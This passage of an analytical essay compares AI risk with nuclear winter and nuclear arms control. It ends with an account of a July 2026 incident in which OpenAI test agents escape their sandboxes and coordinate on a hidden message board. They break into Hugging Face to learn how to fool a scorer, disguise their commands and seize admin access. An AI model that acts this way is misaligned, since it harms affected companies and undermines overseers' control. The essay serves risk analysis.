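If each of the four quantities could be half or twice the best guess, their product could be sixteen times too high or too low. This helps explain why, as Jehn reports, published estimates range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

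In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a limited war between India and Pakistan. They concluded that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the planet much. Robock's group objected that the Los Alamos team had chosen an area with too little to burn and had simulated too short a time for a firestorm to develop. The Los Alamos scientists replied that Robock's group had made overly pessimistic assumptions. Outsiders have trouble settling the dispute because they cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code. The evidence for Robock's position is also narrow, because it comes from a few researchers who often rely on the same climate simulations.

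Wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it, making it rise further, and it lasted for months. This supports the idea that soot heated by sunlight can rise on its own. But these fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the 2022 study. They also burned forests, so they are weak evidence of how a modern city would burn.

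Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the dispute over nuclear winter to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of it and the weapons physicist Edward Teller called him a "propagandizer". Teller argued that nobody could know how much the planet would cool, though he did not deny that it might. Ross sides with the civilian scientists and thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, because nuclear winter makes a first strike look suicidal. Even if the victim never fired back, smoke from its cities could ruin the attacker's harvests. That interest is a good reason to read the laboratories' work carefully, but it isn't evidence of how much soot a burning city would produce. The civilian scientists aren't neutral either, since many hope their findings will restrain nuclear planners.

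The National Academies' committee mostly declined to judge between the two camps. It did no modelling of its own and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. It judged the fires and the human response to be the most uncertain steps, and warned that uncertainty accumulates along the whole causal chain. For future studies it proposed wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single detonation. The estimate of 5 billion deaths assumes a war with 4,400 weapons used on cities, which is extreme by that standard. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted researchers to look less at extremes and more at the range of possible outcomes. Robock, Xia and Mian cite the Academies to support the claim that smoke from a nuclear war would trigger a nuclear winter, but the committee concluded nothing that firm about any particular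 war.

The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, who served on the committee, told the Bulletin that the work had made her realise how much depends on the fuel at the targets and how the smoke rises. She also considers the omission of fallout a major limitation. The Bulletin's series featured articles and interviews with a handful of specialists, several of them pioneers of nuclear winter research, so it cannot show how opinion is divided among scientists in general. The United Nations panel is due to publish its study in 2027. For now, the evidence supports a real risk of worldwide famine after a large war fought against cities, but it is too weak for a confident estimate of the death toll. The evidence that a small war would cause such a famine is weaker still.

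### Is AI more like nuclear winter than nuclear war?

In February 2024, the security scholars Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack proposed nuclear winter as a better model for AI than nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they criticise the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 for inviting people to imagine AI as a sudden, total catastrophe. They trace this all-or-nothing thinking to the early Cold War, before scientists understood that a nuclear war would also do harm through the climate. They think it drove some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. They argue that AI disrupts global systems in uncertain and complex ways. Disinformation already spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and synthetic media weaken people's shared sense of reality.

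Nuclear winter and loss of control to AI are most alike in how the harm spreads. In a nuclear winter, fires on one continent could lead to bad weather, failed crops and export bans that starve a family in a neutral country on another. A bank or newspaper that has never used AI might likewise suffer if other people's AI systems damage markets and public trust. In both cases the damage depends heavily on how governments and institutions respond, which is the hardest part to forecast.

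But nuclear winter still begins with an event that anyone could date to the hour, and leaders who want to avoid it know what not to do. If people lose influence to AI through many ordinary choices, there may be no such event. A bank automates its loan decisions, a ministry lets software draft its rules, and each step looks sensible to the people taking it. *R* might then come very late or never.

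Soot also falls back to earth, so the climate would largely recover over a decade or so even if governments did nothing, and survivors could plant again. AI systems would not disappear in this way, and companies would have reasons to keep improving them while their former staff forgot how to do the work. Satellites and aircraft can also measure soot, so researchers who disagree about nuclear winter can compare their estimates in tonnes. There is no agreed unit for lost trust or lost influence, and how distrust could lead to the collapse of a society remains mostly conjecture.

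Nuclear winter is slow compared with a missile strike, but the cold would reach its worst within about three years. The National Academies contrast it with global warming, which gives people and ecosystems more time to adapt. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's example is therefore a good model of indirect harm but a poor model of gradual drift.

### How many people each could kill

The worst nuclear winter might kill most people, but probably not everyone. In the 2022 study, Australia could still feed itself after the largest war, mainly on wheat, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries.

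In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. One of them wrote in Common Dreams (2025) that even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely scattered. The team found that extinction by any of these routes would be very hard to cause, though not impossible. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, they also concluded that strict safeguards on command systems prevent AI "at present" from causing the use of nuclear weapons. This could change if governments built AI into the chain of decisions or an AI gained unauthorised access.

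This is fairly reassuring about one route to extinction, but it does not cover a civilisational catastrophe or a loss of control that kills nobody.

The same limitation affects the best-known forecasts that cover both risks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 80 experts debated the dangers of the century. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

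| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagreed about which catastrophe was more likely, but both thought AI several times more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Months of debate did little to bring their views closer. The experts' median probability of extinction was a quarter of their median probability of catastrophe for AI, and about a fourteenth for nuclear war. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the two medians may come from different people.

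These forecasts predate ChatGPT. When the institute checked the tournament's early questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so that July. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so we can't tell from the check whose long-term forecast to trust. In a separate nuclear study in 2024, the institute used a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths. The median expert gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster 1%.

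The threshold of 10% within five years excludes a good deal. By the figures of the 2022 famine study, the smallest war would kill at most 282 million people, about 4% of the population, and would not count. The larger wars would, because the famine comes so soon after the fires. A slower killer could do much more damage and escape. If a harm kills a constant share *m* of people each year, it qualifies only if

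1 − (1 − *m*)^5 > 0.1,

which requires *m* to be more than about 2.1%. A harm that killed 1.5% of people every year for thirty years would kill more than a third of them, leaving births aside, without ever counting as a catastrophe.

A slow loss of control might kill nobody, and it would then count as zero even if it were complete. So the low figures for AI catastrophe are not evidence that people will keep control. The organisers had a sound reason for counting deaths, because forecasters need questions whose answers can eventually be checked. But they could also ask such questions about control, for example whether a government in 2050 could switch off the AI systems that run its power grid and keep the power on without them.

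## The Baruch Plan of 1946: what a visible shock made possible

Nobody knew about nuclear winter in 1945, but people were frightened because one aircraft had destroyed a city with one bomb. Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to put the dangerous parts of its nuclear industry under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs. The offer failed, but people who want international control of AI still cite it because it shows how much a sudden, visible disaster can change a government's position.

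Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) suggests that the atomic bomb mattered so much because it was new and intimidating. The number of deaths does not explain the shock. The bomb killed about 70,000 people in Hiroshima at once and 140,000 within five months, but incendiary bombs had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single day in March 1945, and nobody proposed an international authority to control them. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), and found that no other weapon of the 1940s attracted such radical proposals.

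### The same idea before and after Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had the main idea a year before the bombing. In 1944 he urged President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. His memorandum called for a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how to check that states complied or what would happen to existing weapons.

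Neither leader acted on it, and accounts differ on why. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, who rejected the idea outright. Zaidi and Dafoe think Bohr had little effect on Roosevelt, except to make him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. They date Bohr's meeting with Churchill to May and his meeting with Roosevelt to August, which fits Ord's order of events only if Bohr had first reached Roosevelt through someone else. They add that Roosevelt disliked contradicting people to their faces and preferred to object later, so Bohr may have misread him.

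Ord argues that in hindsight Bohr's plan had little downside, since Soviet spies were already stealing the secrets it would have shared. Ord is less sure it was a good idea given what was known in 1944. It is also unclear what Stalin would have done with the offer.

After August 1945, American officials took up much the same idea. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had advised Roosevelt in December 1944 to give the Soviets no atomic information without a real concession in return, such as a freer political system. In September 1945 he proposed to the cabinet a covenant under which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bombs it had. In November Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science administrator, drafted a plan in stages that began with exchanging basic science and ended with converting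 American bombs to peaceful uses. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, took a version of it to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons for this change besides fear of the bomb. The war had discredited ordinary politics, governments were already building new institutions such as the United Nations, and the scientists who had made the bomb were using their new prestige to campaign for control. Some supporters also had private motives. Stimson was about to retire and risked little. The shock had also made international control respectable, which made it useful to people who did not much believe in it. Byrnes had taken a harder line until he found that the bomb did not help him in negotiations, and he later set up a committee on international control partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department.

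### What the authority would have owned, inspected and punished

Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired Byrnes's committee with David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. They asked a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer to write a detailed plan, which appeared in March 1946 as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every plant and laboratory whose work could lead to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations, which the authority would fuel and inspect. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries so that no country would have a decisive lead if the system broke down and each government seized the plants on its soil.

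Ownership would also have made cheating easier to recognise. Where states may mine uranium, an inspector who finds a national mine has to work out what the uranium is for. Under the plan, only the authority could have mined uranium, so any national mine would have been a violation. In *R* + *D* < *N*, this would have brought *R* forward to a time when a cheating state still needed months or years to build a weapon.

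The plan had a technical weakness. The consultants hoped to "denature" power station fuel by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element, that would spoil it for bombs but not for reactors. They admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse this. Other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical, and it never worked.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead", a phrase that Williams (2005) quotes and in which "quick" means living. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own. The three proposals differed on the points that mattered most:

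| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous materials and plants | The authority owns them all, including mines | The authority runs the dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | States keep them |
| Punishment for cheating | Relies on openness and a balance of plants | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Each state's own laws |
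| Veto in the Security Council | Left open | None on atomic matters | Applies to all atomic matters |
| American bombs | The US gives them up in phases once the authority exists | The US gives them up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

In its history of the episode, Los Alamos National Laboratory stresses that Baruch added punishment as a means of enforcing the plan, where Oppenheimer's group had relied on transparency and on cooperation between Washington and Moscow. Baruch then spent much of the negotiation on the veto. Critics such as Acheson pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules.

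### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the steps mattered more than the veto. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch's first step would have required it to reveal both. The United States would still have had its bombs, factories, bombers and bases, and it could have abandoned the plan and kept what it had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Gromyko Plan put the risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that nobody else was making any.

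The difficulty is a general one. Suppose that a deal has several stages and that either side can quit after any of them. Let *V* be what the completed deal is worth to a state, *p* the chance that the other side will see it through, and *Q* what the state could keep by quitting now. Leaving aside what it would lose if the other side quit first, the state carries on only if

*pV* > *Q*.

Under the Baruch Plan, *Q* stayed high for the United States almost to the end, so the Soviet Union had good reason to doubt that the Americans would finish, and its own *p* was low. Negotiators can change *Q* by reordering the stages, but they can do much less about *p*, which was falling on both sides in 1946 as the two governments quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran and the Americans discovered Soviet atomic spies.

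Researchers disagree about how much the unfair order mattered. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed anyway. Stalin had fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Stalin regarded that exposure as a threat in itself.

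Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger case, though they concede that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. A fairer plan would have been harder to refuse, but there is little sign that Stalin would have accepted it. On this reading, Boudreaux's warning about AI still describes a condition that an agreement must meet, but meeting it would not guarantee an agreement.

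The Americans weren't eager either. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a weaker one, because they expected their country to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and few people knew enough about that effort to question him. Officials who believed Groves thought they had a long time to respond, so they saw little need to hurry. Bush and a colleague had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

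In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 in the world.

### The treaties that followed the Cuban crisis

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it, but owns no mines and cannot punish anyone. The larger agreements came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

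Officials at the time expected the bomb to spread quickly. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a document in which Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, predicted that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan. He thought many others would follow as bombs became cheaper. American and Soviet diplomats began serious talks in Geneva in 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the five states that had tested them by 1967 promise to pursue disarmament, and all may use nuclear energy peacefully. McNamara's forecast was far too high, as only nine states have the bomb today.

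The treaty depends on safeguards, the checks by which the IAEA verifies that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the records with what they find. They aim to notice in time if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

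Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this success with the Baruch Plan. According to Hatz, they argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. The treaty also required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have, because it let them keep their arsenals. The 1970s agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks did not shrink those arsenals much either, as ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* acknowledges, but they prepared the way for treaties that did.

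Much of this structure is gone. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. In May the members of the NPT ended their five-yearly review without agreeing on a document, although the chair had cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles. France plans a larger arsenal, and the United States is building new missile defences. The centre doubts that anyone can rebuild superpower arms control for three rival nuclear powers, now that China is expanding its forces.

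### Whether the effect of a shock fades

Support for international control collapsed quickly among the people who had to carry it out. Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946. A year later Oppenheimer himself asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

A disaster can persuade people that something must be done but leave them to disagree about what. Americans still feared the bomb in February 1946, but public and official support for sharing control of it dropped sharply that month, when they learned of the Soviet spies. The power of the weapon, which had seemed a reason to share control of it, now seemed a reason to guard it. The shock of Hiroshima had also pushed Stalin to speed up his own bomb project within weeks.

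The Cuban crisis worked better partly because it frightened both governments at once. Within ten months they agreed on a test ban, which required little of them. Neither had to give up a weapon, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad, so they didn't need the inspectors they had quarrelled over since 1946.

The failures of 2026 are weak evidence that the effect of a shock fades over decades. Few serving officials can remember 1962, which may have made them less cautious. But Perry World House attributes the end of New START to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up, which would have strained the treaty whatever people remembered. The NPT remains in force despite the failed review, and its inspectors are still working. Its members made it permanent in 1995, whereas New START had an expiry date.

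The record suggests only that a shock can make a radical proposal politically possible for months, and that governments which use those months to create a lasting institution may benefit from it long after other worries have replaced the fear. Zaidi and Dafoe show how hard it is to do this without preparation. Because the bomb was secret until August 1945, officials began to think seriously about controlling it only after it had been used, and they wrote their plans in a hurry while also rebuilding Europe.

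### Uranium and chips, warheads and files

A shock might make governments willing to control AI, but they would still need something they could control. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities.

They grant that the two technologies are alike in one important way, since both depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier AI model needs large numbers of advanced chips. Few countries can make such chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whom Hatz cites, base their case for controls on this dependence. Chips are tangible and have a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them in ways they can't control data or algorithms. Baker (2023), also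 in Hatz's review, studied how inspectors verified nuclear treaties and concluded that AI treaties might be no harder to verify, provided that they deal with hardware and that governments develop the methods in advance.

Chips are harder to find than uranium, however, because they give off no radiation. They also have countless innocent uses. And a limit on chips may weaken with time. AI is becoming much cheaper, so a later developer may need fewer chips to match today's best systems. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every *h* years, and a dangerous system needs *k* times as much as an outlaw developer can hide, it comes within that developer's reach after

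*h* × log₂ *k*

years. With *k* = 100 and a halving every year, that is between six and seven years. These figures are only an illustration.

Nuclear technology became cheaper too. Ord notes that after the war small teams built working centrifuges, which separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the Manhattan Project's methods. But physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, so inspectors can still look for missing kilograms. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI, so an agency that counted chips would have to keep lowering its thresholds.

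The finished products differ even more. Every bomb needs its own fissile material. In the Manhattan Project, each uranium-235 bomb took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and separating the isotopes used about 60% of the budget. A developer pays to train an AI model once, and anyone who has the file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy it at almost no cost. After Soviet spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union still had to wait years for reactors and factories to make the plutonium, whereas a spy who stole a model's weights would already have the finished product. Klyman and Piliero add that if a company publishes a model's weights, users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, and that models one generation behind the best are often free to download.

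This is their strongest point, but running a model also takes chips. A thief needs only a few to run one copy but a data centre to run a million. Chip controls could therefore limit the scale at which people use a stolen model, even if the controls cannot stop it from spreading. They would help less against some dangers, since a single copy might be enough to help someone design a pathogen.

Klyman and Piliero also point out that states ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas in 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and strategy, compares the head of an AI company with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Both make decisions that could harm millions, but voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse their illegal orders, while the head of a company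 answers mainly to investors. The military also guards every warhead, while AI companies earn money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. The article cites the agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026 as a sign that AI will be harder to keep in custody than warheads.

Private ownership of AI need not rule out a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest the same rule for AI. Perry World House sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies publish some of their standards and testing practices, and diplomats can refer to these without revealing military secrets.

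The line between civil and military use is less clear than people assume for both nuclear technology and AI. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel. Klyman and Piliero describe a sharp nuclear boundary, since power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, but that boundary exists because governments agreed on limits and sent inspectors to measure compliance. Their argument about AI is still sound, because a system that helps a chemist find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and inspectors have no measurement comparable to uranium's enrichment level to determine which it will do.

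The superpowers could accept limits on warheads because extra ones add little once a state can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which better AI would add little. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old one changes its position in the world, whereas the advantage from AI comes in degrees. A government that agreed to stop improving its AI might therefore feel that it was losing something every year.

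Finally, it was already clear in 1946 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. AI has caused no comparable mass death, and experts and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. That July the Chinese premier proposed a world organisation for AI. Both speeches came before the AI incidents of 2026.

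### An "IAEA for AI"

The best-known proposal to carry nuclear institutions over to AI is an international agency modelled on the IAEA. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and leaders of OpenAI have suggested one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an international institution to govern AI. In the versions Hatz reviews, the agency would set safety standards, do technical research, help countries use AI safely and inspect those that might be breaking the rules.

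Critics reply that the IAEA has often struggled to enforce its rules, although it deals with heavy, radioactive materials in known places. An AI agency would have to track software that changes within months and passes between companies and private users. It would also lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima. Many of the scholars in Hatz's review therefore prefer several overlapping bodies to a single agency modelled on the IAEA.

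Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI than what they possess. They cite the 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and they mention the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible model, although no agency inspects compliance with it. The weakness of this approach is that states can more easily break rules of conduct undetected, which is also why they agree to them more readily than to inspections. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years.

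The proposal looks more practical if the agency has a narrower job. It could register large stocks of advanced chips, inspect big data centres and require notice before a company trains a very large model. It could not recall a published model or judge every use of one. But it might notice a secret attempt to build something far more powerful than existing systems, which would leave more time to respond before a sudden catastrophe. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report sought a similar warning about bombs.

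Inspection would do much less about a slow catastrophe. The nuclear agreements worked, when they did, because a hidden bomb programme leaves objects that inspectors can find. A country whose ministries and firms gradually came to depend on AI could declare every chip it owned and pass every inspection.

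## The AI agent attack on Hugging Face in July 2026: a loss of control that people could see

No AI disaster has shocked governments as Hiroshima did. The closest event so far was in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot", the usual term for a limited, visible harm that shows a larger danger is real.

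### How the attack unfolded

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on its public models to measure the agents' full abilities. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

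The dates below come from the company's post and from OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplies software |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team noticed some of their activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
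| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed the service; OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to investigate |
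| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced this publicly |

Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test were on the message board. These 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

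Many of these agents had tasks that OpenAI had made impossible by mistake. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), wrongly said that the agents broke in to look for the answers.

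### Who noticed, and who could stop it

In the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983, everyone in the room knew at once that a decision was needed. At OpenAI, different people saw different parts of the problem. One team noticed the message board in late May, and the staff who handled the June alert also knew about it. But the leaders who dealt with the crash in early July did not know about the board, so they repaired the service and let the tests continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

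In the condition *R* + *D* < *N*, *R* must therefore be the date on which someone with the power to act understands the danger. By that measure, OpenAI recognised the danger nine days after the attack began and about eight weeks after the first signs. It found out partly by accident, when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

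Hugging Face was quicker, detecting the break-in within days by using AI to pick out suspicious signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It had to use a freely available Chinese model instead. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems but had no way to switch them off.

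OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, and on 27 June its staff considered doing so. In the nuclear cases, officers who doubted a missile warning did nothing, which was the safe choice. OpenAI's staff also did nothing when they were unsure, but that let the agents keep running. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

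The company also says its latest monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That probably makes the system look better than it is, since OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. But OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July and wasn't running them on this test, which was at least part of the failure.

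### How much harm, and how close a call

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and saw some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers the public, and nobody was hurt. The nuclear false alarms did even less damage, but a wrong decision during one might have started a nuclear war, whereas a longer attack on Hugging Face would have meant more stolen data. The attack had already faded by 13 July, mainly because many of the agents' runs had ended and the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

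The part of the incident that came closest to a loss of control happened next, inside OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of the company's research computers. People could still stop them, so this was not a full loss of control. Staff shut down the tests, and by 23 July they had locked away the weights of the research models, though they found another copy still running on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this episode, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of it.

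The researchers' inquiry had limits too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands. The researchers also needed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to help read the transcripts. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes them as saying they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

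One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, found the incident far more serious than she had expected. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares it with how AI agents were known to cheat six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test to make it pass. She writes that, relative to that starting point, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company, which they could use to corrupt the company's monitoring and later models.

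Her percentage is hard to assess because nobody knows how far there is left to go or whether the rest will be as easy. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published record shows them planning to take over anything. Still, she saw the evidence firsthand, and the change she describes is real. Over a thousand agents had kept a joint project going for days, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to help it.

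### Surety

OpenAI failed to ensure what the American military calls surety. War on the Rocks, citing a Pentagon handbook, explains that surety means nuclear weapons are "safe, secure, and under positive control". They should not go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, and nobody should be able to use them without a valid order. War on the Rocks doubts that AI companies can meet this standard while they sell wide access to their models. Anthropic first limited Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, to trusted users who could repair weaknesses in their software, but War on the Rocks considers this a modest exception.

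Wide release does not explain the July attack, although it does make AI hard to keep secure, because every new user might misuse a model. Only a few OpenAI employees could use the research model behind the attack, and the company's public products were better protected than its private tests. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Positive control failed in July, and it could have failed at a company with no customers. Engineers can find out what an agent will do only by letting it act, whereas a warhead can sit in storage for decades without doing anything.

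The agents' message board also had no way to show who was allowed to give an order, which is a basic part of nuclear command. An American president has to prove their identity before ordering a launch. One agent, about to run code on Hugging Face's systems, wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on.

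### Machines as players

Kluth thinks the metaphors of nuclear strategy fail once AI models act for themselves, because nuclear strategists assumed that people would be the only players. He adds that AI does not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. He concludes that people must stay involved in every decision and go no faster than they can think.

An agent pursues a goal if it keeps changing its methods until it gets nearer to a particular result, whether or not it feels or wants anything. In July, after OpenAI blocked one route and erased the message board, agents found another route and built another board within three days. The computers behind the false alarms, by contrast, displayed wrong information, and the error did not change while officers examined it.

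The agents would also be hard to fit into a strategist's model, which must specify what each side stands to gain, because they spent days pursuing a gain that did not exist. They also differed from one another. A few refused to take part and called the attack unethical in their reasoning. According to Platformer, three to six briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

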